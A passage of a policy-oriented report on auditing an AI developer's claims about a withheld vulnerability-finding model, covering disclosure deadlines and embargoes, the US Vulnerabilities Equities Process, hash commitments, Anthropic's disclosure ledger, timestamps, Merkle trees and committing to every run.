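Two international standards describe the procedure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a software company's dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing notices. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the company confirms and repairs a flaw internally. Neither sets a fixed deadline, so finders and coordinators have set their own.

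The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes vulnerability reports between finders and maintainers. It normally discloses a vulnerability 45 days after first trying to contact the maintainer, whether or not a patch exists, though it can move the date in unusual cases.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, chose a 90-day disclosure deadline. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously worked for more than a decade without deadlines, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, maintainers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws the team had reported under a deadline, and one company responded 40% faster than before. The team that designed the policy reported these figures, and other things changed over the same years, but the figures are consistent with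 companies fixing flaws faster when they can't postpone publication.

In 2021 Google Project Zero added 30 days for users to install a patch before it publishes details of the vulnerability. Its *90+30 policy* gives two examples: if the patch arrives on day 47, details follow on day 77, and if it arrives on day 83, they follow on day 113. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details then, unless the company promises a patch within another 14 days.

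In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of early notices. Willis (2025) announced that the team would disclose the existence of each report within about a week of filing it. According to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the notice gives the company or project, the product, the filing date and the deadline, but not the flaw itself. Willis wanted to speed up repairs that pass through several companies, as when a phone maker must build a chip maker's fix into its own product. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, includes a report to Apple about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

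Much shorter limits apply on linux-distros, a private mailing list where makers of Linux versions prepare patches together under an embargo, an agreement to keep a vulnerability secret until a set date. Under Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, the embargo can last at most 14 days, and preferably fewer than seven. The limit can be this short partly because reporters are asked to have a fix ready first, so the embargo covers only the time needed to prepare updates.

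Anthropic adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline and a wait of about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. In November 2026, both Anthropic and Project Zero abandoned their old rules. On 13 November, Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days and announced that it would shorten its single deadline in steps. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports the team's argument that language models help attackers find the same flaws during the embargo and turn patches into exploits almost at once. The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and could no longer negotiate over each one.

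Anthropic followed three days later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* quotes the company as saying that its old rule assumed bugs would be fixed at human speed and rarely found independently by others, and that "neither assumption holds today". The new terms are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

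| Rule | Details if there is no patch | Details if there is a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Normally by day 45 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 90 | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | Day 90; day 60 from 2 February 2027; day 30 from 3 January 2028 | The same day as without a patch |
| linux-distros | Day 14 at the latest | Day 14 at the latest |
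| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | Day 90 | About 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | Day 30 for critical and high severity, day 45 for the rest | 30 days after the patch |

Anthropic's rules are harder to apply than the table suggests. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, by Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, points out that the old policy promised details after 90 days or a patch, "whichever comes first", but elsewhere promised to wait 45 days after the patch. The new policy makes the same two statements with shorter periods. The two statements are compatible if the company shares a warning at the earlier date and full technical details at the later one. An auditor checking whether the company kept its deadline should therefore ask which details were due.

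Project Zero's reasons for hurrying also weaken its older defence of deadlines. The team used to argue that publishing a few unpatched flaws barely helped attackers, because turning a report into a reliable attack took a lot of skilled work. If models now do that work easily, each missed deadline does more harm than it did in 2019. The team answers that secrecy protects users less than before, since attackers may find the flaw anyway. Whether users gain from the change depends on how many companies patch within the new limits.

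### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

The best-known large embargo concerned flaws in processors. On 1 June 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about a flaw later named Spectre, and he soon reported a related flaw, Meltdown. Both let a program read data it should not have been able to access, such as another program's passwords. Several university and industry teams independently discovered one or both flaws that year.

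The usual deadline would have fallen on 30 August, but the fixes required simultaneous changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services. Project Zero therefore made a rare exception, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. For months, people at competing chip makers, software companies and cloud providers knew about the flaws and prepared patches.

The secret came out because Linux developers discuss their code in public, which made some of the repair work visible. Late in 2017 they were rushing in a large change to how the system separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down, and nobody explained the hurry. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote in a public message that his company's processors were not vulnerable to the attacks the change guarded against, and the message gave a strong hint about how those attacks worked.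 On 2 January the technology site The Register described a serious flaw in Intel's processors. Google and the others published the next day, six days early and 216 days after Horn's report.

So a large group can keep a dangerous secret for seven months, which is longer than most audits would need. But the embargo also kept some people from preparing. The developers of FreeBSD learned of the flaws only in late December, and smaller cloud companies learned of them from the news. Intel did not inform CERT/CC or the US government's emergency response team before the story broke, so the bodies that normally advise the public had no time to prepare their advice.

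An audit of a withheld model can leak in the same indirect way. A maintainer might publish an unusual patch on the day an auditor visits, or a partner might suddenly take a system offline. The parties should agree beforehand who may declare the embargo broken and what each of them will publish the same day.

### What an auditor can borrow

A fixed end date keeps secrecy from becoming permanent, but only if someone other than the party keeping the secret can enforce it. When a company misses a Project Zero deadline, Project Zero can publish because it has the details. Anthropic sets and enforces its own publication deadlines. In June 2026 Garrity counted ten findings that were still secret after the company's 90-day limit, with 168 more due to reach it within 30 days. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 extra days on serious flaws that had already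 passed the limit. The extension may well have protected users, but it shows how easily a company can move a deadline it sets for itself. An audit agreement could instead place the confidential findings with an outside body, which would publish them on the agreed date unless a maintainer gave a reason for delay.

The linux-distros list shows how to limit and record who knows about a vulnerability. Openwall publicly names the member organisations, including Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu, and anyone who posts to the list accepts written duties. Openwall also publishes how long embargoes last. In the first ten months of 2026, it recorded 139 embargoed reports, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. At least four embargoes lasted more than a month despite the 14-day limit, the longest almost 58 days. The public can see these violations only because Openwall kept a record. An auditor should keep a similar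 one, with the name of each person who saw a finding and the dates.

Restricting knowledge also has drawbacks. Project Zero normally refuses to let third parties see its reports early, because it has seen leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Project Glasswing ran into a related problem when confidentiality agreements, which its partners had at first requested, stopped them from sharing what they found. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that Anthropic later let partners share findings with other companies, regulators and the public. Congressman Josh Gottheimer had objected that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had pressed for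 the same change in private. An audit contract should state that an auditor who finds a flaw attackers are already using is free to warn the maintainer at once.

A neutral coordinator can help when the finder and the maintainer don't trust each other or have lost contact. From January, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, down from 30. A coordinator could also help an audit by passing the auditor's questions to maintainers and returning their answers, without the developer learning which maintainers the auditor chose.

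Auditors could use early notices as a model for publishing in stages. They could release the overall conclusion immediately, the names of the affected projects after the patches are released, and technical details once users have had time to update. Anthropic's public ledger also discloses in stages, but it names the project only when the disclosure window closes.

Naming a product early is probably riskier now than when Project Zero began its trial. The team argued that attackers would learn nothing useful from a notice about, say, a flaw in Android's media software, because all complex software has flaws. But in Fort's experiments, small, cheap models did well once somebody told them where to look. Naming a whole operating system gives away little, but naming a small component could save an attacker most of the search, so an auditor should name only broad categories until there is a patch.

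Maintainers are the best independent witnesses, because false reports waste their time. In Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla, for example, Anthropic filed its first Firefox report in Mozilla's tracking system. A Mozilla researcher then got in touch, looked at several more reports, and encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one first. Mozilla is unlikely to have invited more reports if the first ones had been worthless.

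The auditor should choose the maintainers from the complete list of reports, since a developer would naturally suggest the satisfied ones. Some maintainers also benefit from the developer's donations or free access, so the auditor should ask about that before relying on their opinion. Useful questions concern facts a maintainer can look up:

- When did the report arrive?
- Did you already know about the flaw?
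- Did you reproduce it, and how serious was it?
- How much did you have to correct in the report or the suggested patch?

The answers to the second question also affect the comparison claim. If other people often report the same flaws within weeks, the withheld model is finding flaws that others can find without it. If they rarely do, the model may have an unusual ability, or others may not have looked. Garrity noticed several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, and one case where Aisle had supplied a fix for OpenSSL, another encryption library, well before Anthropic reported the flaw. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that duplicate reports to its reward programme are at 15 times their 2023 level. That figure is harder to interpret because total reports have also grown, and Google does not say by how much. For an audit, the useful number is the share of the developer's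 reported flaws that someone else found independently during the embargo.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Government hackers also find zero-days, and have to choose between telling the maintainer and keeping the flaw for spying. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. It is one of the few established procedures for reviewing a decision to withhold dangerous technical knowledge. It works roughly as follows:

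1. An agency that learns of an unpublished flaw reports it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they have an interest and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, they negotiate, and a board decides if they cannot settle it. The board includes intelligence agencies and the military, but also the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security.
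4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maintainer within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

People who want the flaw repaired therefore argue against people who want to use it. The board weighs how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the government would lose by disclosing it. A developer that withholds a model faces similar questions but usually answers them alone.

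The process has well-known gaps. The agencies may be unable to disclose a flaw that a foreign government or a company supplied under a confidentiality agreement. In 2016 the FBI paid for a method of unlocking a terrorist's iPhone but did not submit the flaw for review, saying it had not bought the technical details. Critics also object that the NSA, which benefits from keeping flaws secret, runs the secretariat, and that nobody outside the government takes part. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years. Microsoft patched it in March 2017, and two months later attackers used it against unpatched computers in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

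The US government was late to report publicly on the vulnerabilities it discloses, and it still reports little. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. Congress later required annual reports with an unclassified part. In the first figures made public from these reports, for 2023, the government said it had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept, so readers cannot calculate the share it disclosed.

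Auditors should ask AI developers for the kind of figure that is missing here, so a company that publishes how many partners it admitted should also publish how many applicants it turned away. The yearly review is worth copying, but it should happen more often for a withheld model because competitors may catch up in less than a year. The review would also need someone to represent the organisations without access, as the Commerce Department can represent business on the American board.

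### Where the comparison fails

An embargo on a vulnerability usually ends with a repair. Once every library has installed the corrected loans program, knowing about the forgotten check is no longer useful to an attacker. A model's ability to find flaws remains useful even after defenders repair the ones it has found, because it can find more in the next version of the software or in programs nobody has scanned. A developer who withholds a model "until the flaws are patched" has therefore set no release date, and the condition may never be met.

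Blocking dangerous requests is the closest thing to a patch, but it leaves the model's ability in place. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an October test in which Anthropic set the blocks on its public model Opus 5.5 for different groups of users and tried ten simulated cyber operations five times for each group. The blocks stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt under the settings for ordinary users. The model completed four attempts under the settings for users approved for defensive work, and 34 under those for users approved for authorised attacks. The number completed depended on who Anthropic thought the user was, whereas a patch removes a flaw for everyone.

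A withheld model also has no disclosure deadline. Project Zero can threaten a software company with publication because the finder and the maintainer are different parties and both have the details. A model's developer discovers the danger, holds the model and decides how long to withhold it. Nobody outside can publish the model on day 90, and nobody should, given the possible harm. Anthropic decided by itself in October to widen access to its restricted models. The only outside pressure resembling a deadline comes from competitors, who may release something just as capable before defenders are ready, much like rediscovery during an embargo.

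The auditor can still set deadlines for publishing the evidence and for reviewing the decision to withhold the model. Requiring details of a patched flaw to be published within 60 days is reasonable, but requiring the model's release by then would ignore the reason for withholding it.

Public evidence also arrives too late to settle the original dispute. In May, Anthropic called disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. Suppose the company reported a flaw on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview, and the maintainer released a patch on day 90. Under the rules then in force, full details would follow 45 days later, on 20 August, about ten weeks after the company put Fable 5 on general release. Under the rules for 2027, a serious flaw reported on the same day and patched on day 30 would become fully public on day 60, 6 June. A bank that needed to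 act on the warning in April would still have had to wait two months for the details it needed to judge it.

An auditor can speak to maintainers during the embargo to verify a vulnerability report sooner, then publish only the conclusion. In the wolfSSL case, the maintainer could have confirmed the report on the day it arrived, more than two months before Anthropic's public account.

### When maintainers cannot keep up

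All of this assumes that maintainers have time to read the reports, and in 2026 many did not. In May, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had told it they were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who find flaws in open-source software, had stopped accepting new reports because so many flaws were being found with AI. Reports to linux-distros from January to July rose from 44 in 2025, by Openwall's count, to 91 in 2026.

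Suppose the volunteers who maintain the library software receive ten valid reports a month and can fix four, in order of arrival. A report that arrives after *t* months has 10*t* reports ahead of it. The volunteers reach it after 10*t*/4 = 2.5*t* months, so it waits 1.5*t* months. They would miss a three-month deadline for every report that arrives after the second month, and a 30-day deadline for every report that arrives after about the first three weeks. A shorter deadline only increases the number of flaws that become public without a patch, unless it also leads someone to pay for more help.

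Companies that build software for profit can add staff, so a deadline may still work on them. But vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change might push them to fix flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others, or lead some to stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Project Zero's staged timetable gives vendors a year to adapt, which addresses their objection to a sudden change but not the concern about volunteer maintainers.

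Some maintainers want less secrecy. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects and was tempted to assume that anyone can find a flaw that a language model has found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. GNOME (2026), which develops a Linux desktop, says the Linux kernel project already makes reports public immediately if they seem AI-generated. GNOME considers this extreme and unkind to maintainers, and chose a 30-day deadline for its own software instead.

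Other maintainers fix flaws quietly and leave the danger out of the description. In the same discussion, Greg KH (2026) quotes an exchange in which Willy Tarreau, who said he had predicted the death of embargoes, described doing this to protect users. Yves-Alexis Perez replied that people who build on the software then miss urgent fixes. An auditor could miss them for the same reason, and would have to ask the maintainer which changes fixed a reported flaw.

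The assumption that anyone can find what a model finds is too broad for a withheld model. It may hold for simple flaws that public models discover every day. But if it held for everything Mythos Preview found, the claim that it finds flaws public models miss would be false. Maintainers who immediately publish reports of the model's findings are assuming that the developer's reason for withholding it is wrong. An auditor can tell them whether that assumption is reasonable by measuring how often others find the same flaws independently.

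Slower reporting reduces the maintainers' workload, but it leaves the developer holding flaws with no deadline for disclosing them. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace before it sends many reports to one project, and the disclosure clock starts only when a report goes out. In May the company had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. If the library's volunteers ask for four reports a month and the model keeps finding ten, the developer will hold 72 unreported flaws after a year. No maintainer can confirm those flaws, and anyone who broke into the company could steal them. The auditor should therefore ask how long each confirmed flaw has gone unreported, and why any serious one has waited a long time.

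Maintainers' overload also distorts the evidence from patches. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, but an unpatched flaw may be real and still waiting for a maintainer to fix it. The company's average from May, two weeks to patch a serious flaw, is too low if it counts only completed repairs, because it leaves out slow repairs that are still unfinished. An auditor can avoid both errors by following all the reports from a single month and recording after 30, 60 and 90 days how many of them the maintainers have confirmed, rejected, patched or not opened.

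The auditor's questions add to the workload of maintainers, some of whom already lack the time to read reports of critical flaws. The auditor should therefore ask few maintainers, offer to pay for their time, and accept short answers. If an overloaded volunteer doesn't reply, the auditor should not count that as evidence against the developer.

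## Committing to a vulnerability without revealing it

Anthropic published hash commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its vulnerability reports, before the embargoes on those reports ended. These guard against a developer rewriting a report during the embargo to fit the patch, or claiming to have known about a flaw that somebody else found.

### How a commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a number of fixed length. The same document always gives the same number, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. SHA-3, a US government standard, comes in several sizes, from SHA-3-224, which produces 224 bits, usually written as 56 characters, to SHA-3-512, which produces 512 bits, or 128 characters.

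Suppose a researcher has written a report *m* about the forgotten check in the library software. She picks a long random number *r*, computes

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

and publishes only *c*. After the patch she publishes *r* and *m*, which cryptographers call opening the commitment. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and see whether it gives *c*.

The scheme is **hiding** if a reader can learn nothing about *m* from *c*, and **binding** if the researcher cannot open *c* with a different report.

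Binding requires collision resistance, meaning that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. Without it, a dishonest researcher could prepare two reports with the same hash, say one about the loans page and one about the login page, and reveal whichever turned out to be right. The random number should also have a fixed length, so that she cannot later move the boundary between *r* and *m*.

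Hiding requires preimage resistance, meaning that nobody can work back from a hash to an input that produces it. But a function with this property could still leak part of the input, so cryptographers also assume that the output of SHA-3 looks random to anyone who does not know *r*.

The random number matters most when the report is short. Suppose the researcher hashes only a note with the project, the type of flaw and the file. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects. If there are 30 types of flaw and each project has 1,000 files, the number of possible notes is

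680 × 30 × 1,000 = 20.4 million.

An attacker who hashes a million notes a second could try them all in about 20 seconds and learn from the match where to look. If the researcher adds a 256-bit random number, *r*, the attacker would have to try every possible note with each of about 10⁷⁷ possible values of *r*. The only extra work for the researcher is keeping *r* safe until she opens the commitment.

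### The 15 hashes of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published 15 SHA-3-224 hashes along with its technical account, seven of reports and eight of demonstration exploits. According to their labels, six concerned ways for an ordinary user to take control of a computer, three concerned cryptography libraries and two concerned attacks on web browsers. The other four concerned a virtual machine monitor (a program that lets several isolated systems share one computer), a phone's lock screen, a remote attack that crashes an operating system, and a logic flaw in the Linux kernel.

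Carlini and colleagues say they rely on preimage resistance, and that "for similar reasons" they cannot later reveal a different document with the same hash. This conclusion is correct, but it depends on collision resistance, because the company writes all the documents itself. The best general method of finding a collision in SHA-3-224 takes about 2¹¹² attempts, or roughly 160 million years at a billion billion attempts a second, so the commitments are binding in practice.

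Anthropic describes each value as the hash of a document and does not mention adding a random number. An outsider would therefore have to guess the document exactly, which is nearly impossible for a report of several pages. But a demonstration exploit can be very short, and another language model might write the same few lines. Anthropic could have removed that risk by adding a random number to each document before hashing it.

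If Anthropic had reported a flaw by 7 April, its 135-day promise meant it had to replace the hash with a link to the document by 20 August. But Anthropic did not publish the report dates, and some reports were still in preparation, so an outsider can't calculate the deadline for each hash.

On 17 July, the page still showed all 15 as hashes. The deadline was still five weeks away, so this does not show that Anthropic broke its promise. But one of them may already have been late under the company's usual practice. Carlini and colleagues wrote that a critical flaw in a cryptography library had become public on the morning of the announcement, and the usual wait of 45 days after a patch would have ended around 22 May. To find out whether Anthropic opened the commitments by 20 August, an auditor should check the current page for links and hash each linked document.

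Some of the flaws behind the April hashes have probably been made public separately. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed a memory flaw that closely fits the April description, in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. It also listed a FreeBSD flaw that lets an ordinary user take control, and the April post had promised a report and an exploit for FreeBSD. There are two candidates for the cryptography flaw, one in wolfSSL and one in the Botan library. To confirm a match, an auditor needs the original April files, byte for byte, because the dashboard uses a different hash function and document format, so its published documents will not match the April hashes even if they describe the same flaws.

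### The format of the disclosure ledger

In May Anthropic began a disclosure ledger, a public list of hash commitments with their status. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each hash is a SHA-3-512 fingerprint of a document in a fixed format, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the document contains:

- the finding's identifier, the project, the title and the type of flaw
- the exact version of the code, and the place in it
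- the times when the company discovered the flaw and created the record
- the severity according to Claude and according to the outside security firm
- the description, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the flaw
- a SHA-256 hash of the demonstration exploit (SHA-256 is an older hash function)

The format puts the fields in alphabetical order, removes the spaces between them and marks missing information as "null". These rules matter because two files with the same content but different spacing have different hashes.

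Including only a hash of the exploit in the report is a good design because Anthropic can keep the exploit secret but can't replace it with a better one later. An auditor who sees the exploit in private can check it against the published hash.

The list of fields does not include a random number. Most entries are still safe, because the reports are usually long and the hash of an unknown exploit is itself impossible to guess. An entry with many missing fields would be weaker. The identifier ends in eight characters, apparently drawn from 32 symbols, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities. If an attacker knew everything except the identifier, project, type of flaw and file, guessing them at a billion tries a second would take up to 700 years. But if the identifier appeared in an email to a maintainer, an attacker who saw that email would have only 20.4 million possibilities to try. Adding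 a random field would remove the need to keep the identifier secret.

Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a vulnerability, its entry shows only the hash and a commitment date. Once the report has gone out, the entry also shows the status, severity ratings and discovery date. When the disclosure window closes, the identifier, project and type of flaw appear, along with a page about the finding and usually the underlying document.

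### Checking one finding

The wolfSSL flaw that allowed forged certificates has the identifier ANT-2026-7DG11TPA. A reader can check its commitment as follows.

1. Open the page about the finding and copy the full hash.
2. Look for the same hash in the oldest copy of the ledger that someone outside Anthropic saved, and note the date of that copy.
3. Download the underlying document without editing it or saving it again, because one extra space or line break changes the hash.
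4. Compute the document's SHA-3-512 hash with an ordinary tool such as OpenSSL.
5. Compare all 128 characters.
6. Read the document and compare it with the patch and the public catalogue entry.

The fifth step is easy to do carelessly, because the dashboard's front page shows only the first 12 characters of each hash. Someone who can try a billion documents a second could produce one that matches those 12 characters in about three days, but could not feasibly match all 128.

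If the hashes differ, the most likely cause is that a browser or text editor changed the spacing, so it makes sense to restore the prescribed format and try again before suspecting the company. A different name for the type of flaw in the last step isn't a cause for concern either, because Anthropic sometimes renames or reclassifies flaws after computing the hash.

For wolfSSL, even a perfect match would not show who knew of the flaw first. wolfSSL released its patch on 8 April, and the ledger did not exist until 22 May, so anybody could have written the document from the patch. wolfSSL's reply to the report on 26 March is much better evidence. The ledger is most useful for flaws that were still secret when an outsider saved the hash.

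### What a match proves

A match proves that the document is the one the developer committed to. If an outsider has a dated record of the hash, the match also proves that the document existed by that date. The ledger's documents contain the original severity ratings, so a reader can see whether the company or the security firm changed its rating afterwards. Anthropic says it marks revised ratings from the firms and shows them beside the originals.

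The match does not prove that the flaw was real, because a false report hashes just as well as a true one. The ledger also contains findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review. The maintainer or a security firm has to reproduce the flaw. (Zero-knowledge proofs, which come later, can show that some kinds of exploit work while keeping them secret.)

The commitment also doesn't prove that the withheld model found the flaw. The ledger covers findings from several Claude models, and the published list of fields doesn't include the model, so an auditor still needs the developer's logs to show which model found a flaw.

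Before the opening, a hash proves even less. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Anyone can rule out literally empty files for the April hashes, because the SHA-3-224 hash of an empty file begins with 6b4e0342 and none of the 15 does. But the hash of a file full of nonsense would look just like theirs, which is the point of the footnote. Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* overstated the case in May when it called the hashes "proof of possession", because a company could copy a hash from somebody else and publish it without having the document.

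The developer can also decide never to open a commitment, since binding only stops it from opening the hash with a different document. An auditor can reduce this problem by picking hashes from the ledger, asking for the documents while they are still secret, and computing the hashes herself. If an outside body holds the documents until an agreed date, it should also check them against the hashes when it receives them, because the developer could deposit the wrong files.

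### Dates and late updates

In its launch text of 22 May, Anthropic said the ledger would make it possible to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By November it had dropped this wording. Anthropic now warns on the dashboard that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed the hash. The newer text is more accurate, but it also means that the "date committed" column is only a statement by the developer.

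The company widens the gap by updating the ledger in batches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported around early September that the ledger had received its first update since launch the previous week. The company's notes list later updates on 2 October and 2 November.

Suppose an entry first appears on 2 October with a commitment date of 3 September, and the maintainer published a patch on 20 September. Anthropic may have written the report on 3 September, but someone could also have written it after reading the patch and entered the earlier date. The hash is consistent with both explanations, so an outsider can conclude only that the report existed by 2 October, which is too late to show that the company knew about the flaw before the patch.

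Garrity also found that the dates given for when findings became public were wrong. The wolfSSL page may be an example, since it dates Anthropic's public account to 2 June, in the middle of the three months in which he saw no updates. This error makes the company look more punctual than it was. There is an innocent explanation, which is that updating in batches saves work, but anyone measuring whether Anthropic kept its deadlines should use saved copies of the ledger rather than the printed dates.

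A careless auditor comparing saved copies of the ledger could mistake two of Anthropic's changes for tampering. Anthropic switched the ledger from Pacific Time to Universal Time after the August update, which moved some dates forward by a day. It also replaced the "Reported to tracker" date with a "Discovered or logged" date, which can be earlier.

### Withdrawn entries

Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger, but it can mark an entry as withdrawn. It may do so because it has retracted the finding, because the flaw was already known, or because it edited the report, which creates a new hash and a new entry. If it withdraws the entry before revealing the finding, the public sees only the old hash and the commitment date, not the reason for the withdrawal.

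A dishonest developer could exploit this even though the commitments are binding. It could commit to 100 doubtful reports, wait for maintainers to confirm 40, then open those and withdraw the other 60. All 40 would match their commitments. Readers would see the 60 withdrawals, but could not tell whether a report was withdrawn because it was a false alarm or because a spelling mistake had been corrected. By Garrity's September count, Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of 2,736 entries, or about 9%. Nothing suggests that it did this, but the share is large enough that the reasons for withdrawal matter. An auditor should see all the withdrawn documents, and each edited entry should point to its replacement.

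Anthropic's rules are stricter after it has revealed a finding. The identifier, project and dates then stay on the ledger, and a withdrawn finding normally keeps its full page, with the date and reason for the withdrawal. If Anthropic reverses the publication itself, however, it removes the report and the underlying document, and only people who saved them can still check the hash.

An auditor could test these rules using a flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform. In June, Garrity linked the flaw's security notice to the finding ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. By November, the dashboard linked the same notice to ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Anthropic may have found the flaw twice and marked one entry as a duplicate, or it may have edited the report. In either case, its rules require the old identifier to remain in the full ledger. An auditor should check for it there and ask for an explanation if it is missing.

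Anthropic also publishes a checksum, a single hash of all the data behind each version of the dashboard. Readers can use it to confirm that a downloaded copy is complete. It can't stop the company from altering past data, because whoever changes the data can also publish a new checksum. Once somebody outside the company has recorded the checksum, it becomes useful evidence of later changes.

### Independent timestamps

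The easiest way to establish the date of a hash is to send it to someone else. On 23 May, for example, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle copied part of the launch text from Anthropic's dashboard to a public open-source security mailing list. The mailing list's archive has a dated copy, so Anthropic cannot change what it said about its totals that day. A message containing the full list of hashes, or just the list's checksum, would protect the hashes in the same way.

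A timestamping service does this more formally. The developer sends it a hash of the report, and the service returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. The service never sees the report itself. The statement's reliability depends on the service's honesty and the security of its signing key, so a careful developer would use two services with different owners.

Another method avoids relying on a single service. OpenTimestamps, a free system, combines many people's hashes and records the result in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public list of transactions that is kept by thousands of computers and extremely expensive to rewrite. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, would use this to date entries in public logs. The log's operator would not control the record, and anyone could check the proof without contacting the service that made it. Bitcoin's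 clock is accurate only to within a couple of hours, but that is close enough for embargoes that last weeks.

All these methods show that a document existed by a certain time, but they don't show when the developer found the flaw, so they can't reveal whether the developer waited a month before sending the hash. An audit agreement should therefore require the developer to get a timestamp within a day of each finding and before contacting the maintainer.

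### Append-only logs and Merkle trees

Timestamps show that an entry is old, but outsiders also need to know that the list is complete, meaning that nobody has removed or changed earlier entries. An append-only log makes such changes detectable, usually with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one.

Take four findings with the hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The developer hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

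- *x* = H(*a*, *b*)
- *y* = H(*c*, *d*)
- root = H(*x*, *y*)

Changing any finding changes the root. To prove that *c* is in the tree, the developer supplies *d* and *x*. The checker computes *y* from *c* and *d*, combines it with *x* and compares the result with the published root. She doesn't need to see *a* or *b*. The number of hashes the developer must supply grows slowly, from two for four findings to at most 13 for the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger.

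The tree also lets people check that a new list contains the old one unchanged. If the developer adds two findings, *e* and *f*, the new root is H(old root, H(*e*, *f*)). Anyone who kept the old root needs only one more hash, H(*e*, *f*), to confirm that the first four findings are unchanged. Web browsers rely on logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

A dishonest operator could still show one root to the auditor and another to the public. Several independent organisations should therefore record or sign each root and compare what they received.

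Anthropic's ledger is small enough to manage without a Merkle tree. Its hashes total less than half a megabyte, so a university could download them every day and compare each copy with the last. Merkle trees are more useful when the list must stay private, such as a complete record of a model's attempts, because the developer can publish a single root and later reveal individual entries to an auditor.

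### Committing to every run

A ledger of findings cannot answer Schneier and Lie's objection that the public has seen only selected successes. A commitment to the report on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, for example, would bind Anthropic to that report and say nothing about the other runs in the same search. To learn how often the model succeeds, an auditor needs the developer to commit to all the runs before anyone knows how they will end:

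1. The developer commits to the exact model file, the instructions, the budget for each run and the number of runs, and obtains a timestamp.
2. The auditor then chooses the software to search.
3. Each run gets a number. When it ends, the developer adds a hash of its complete log to an append-only log, even if the model found nothing or the run crashed.
4. The developer publishes the final root, and the auditor checks that the number of logs equals the number of planned runs.
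5. The auditor picks runs at random, reads their logs and repeats a few of them.

The auditor chooses the software after the commitment, so the developer has no results to select from. If the developer chose the software, it could search 20 programs in secret and then announce a plan for the one where the model did best. Every log would still be complete, and every hash would still match.

Hashes cannot show that a log is truthful, since a developer could fabricate the log and then commit to it. The auditor can make fabrication riskier for the developer by repeating some runs. Language models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so the auditor has to compare success rates over several attempts. Billing and computer records can show whether a run used about as much computing power as its log implies.

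The procedure also cannot show that logs are complete if the developer did not commit to them at the time. A developer that committed only to its successes in April can hand over the remaining logs in December, but it could have deleted some of them first. For a search that has already finished, the auditor has to look for gaps in the run numbers and compare the logs with the computing bills, or ask the developer to run part of the search again under the new rules.

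## Checking a developer's published vulnerability counts

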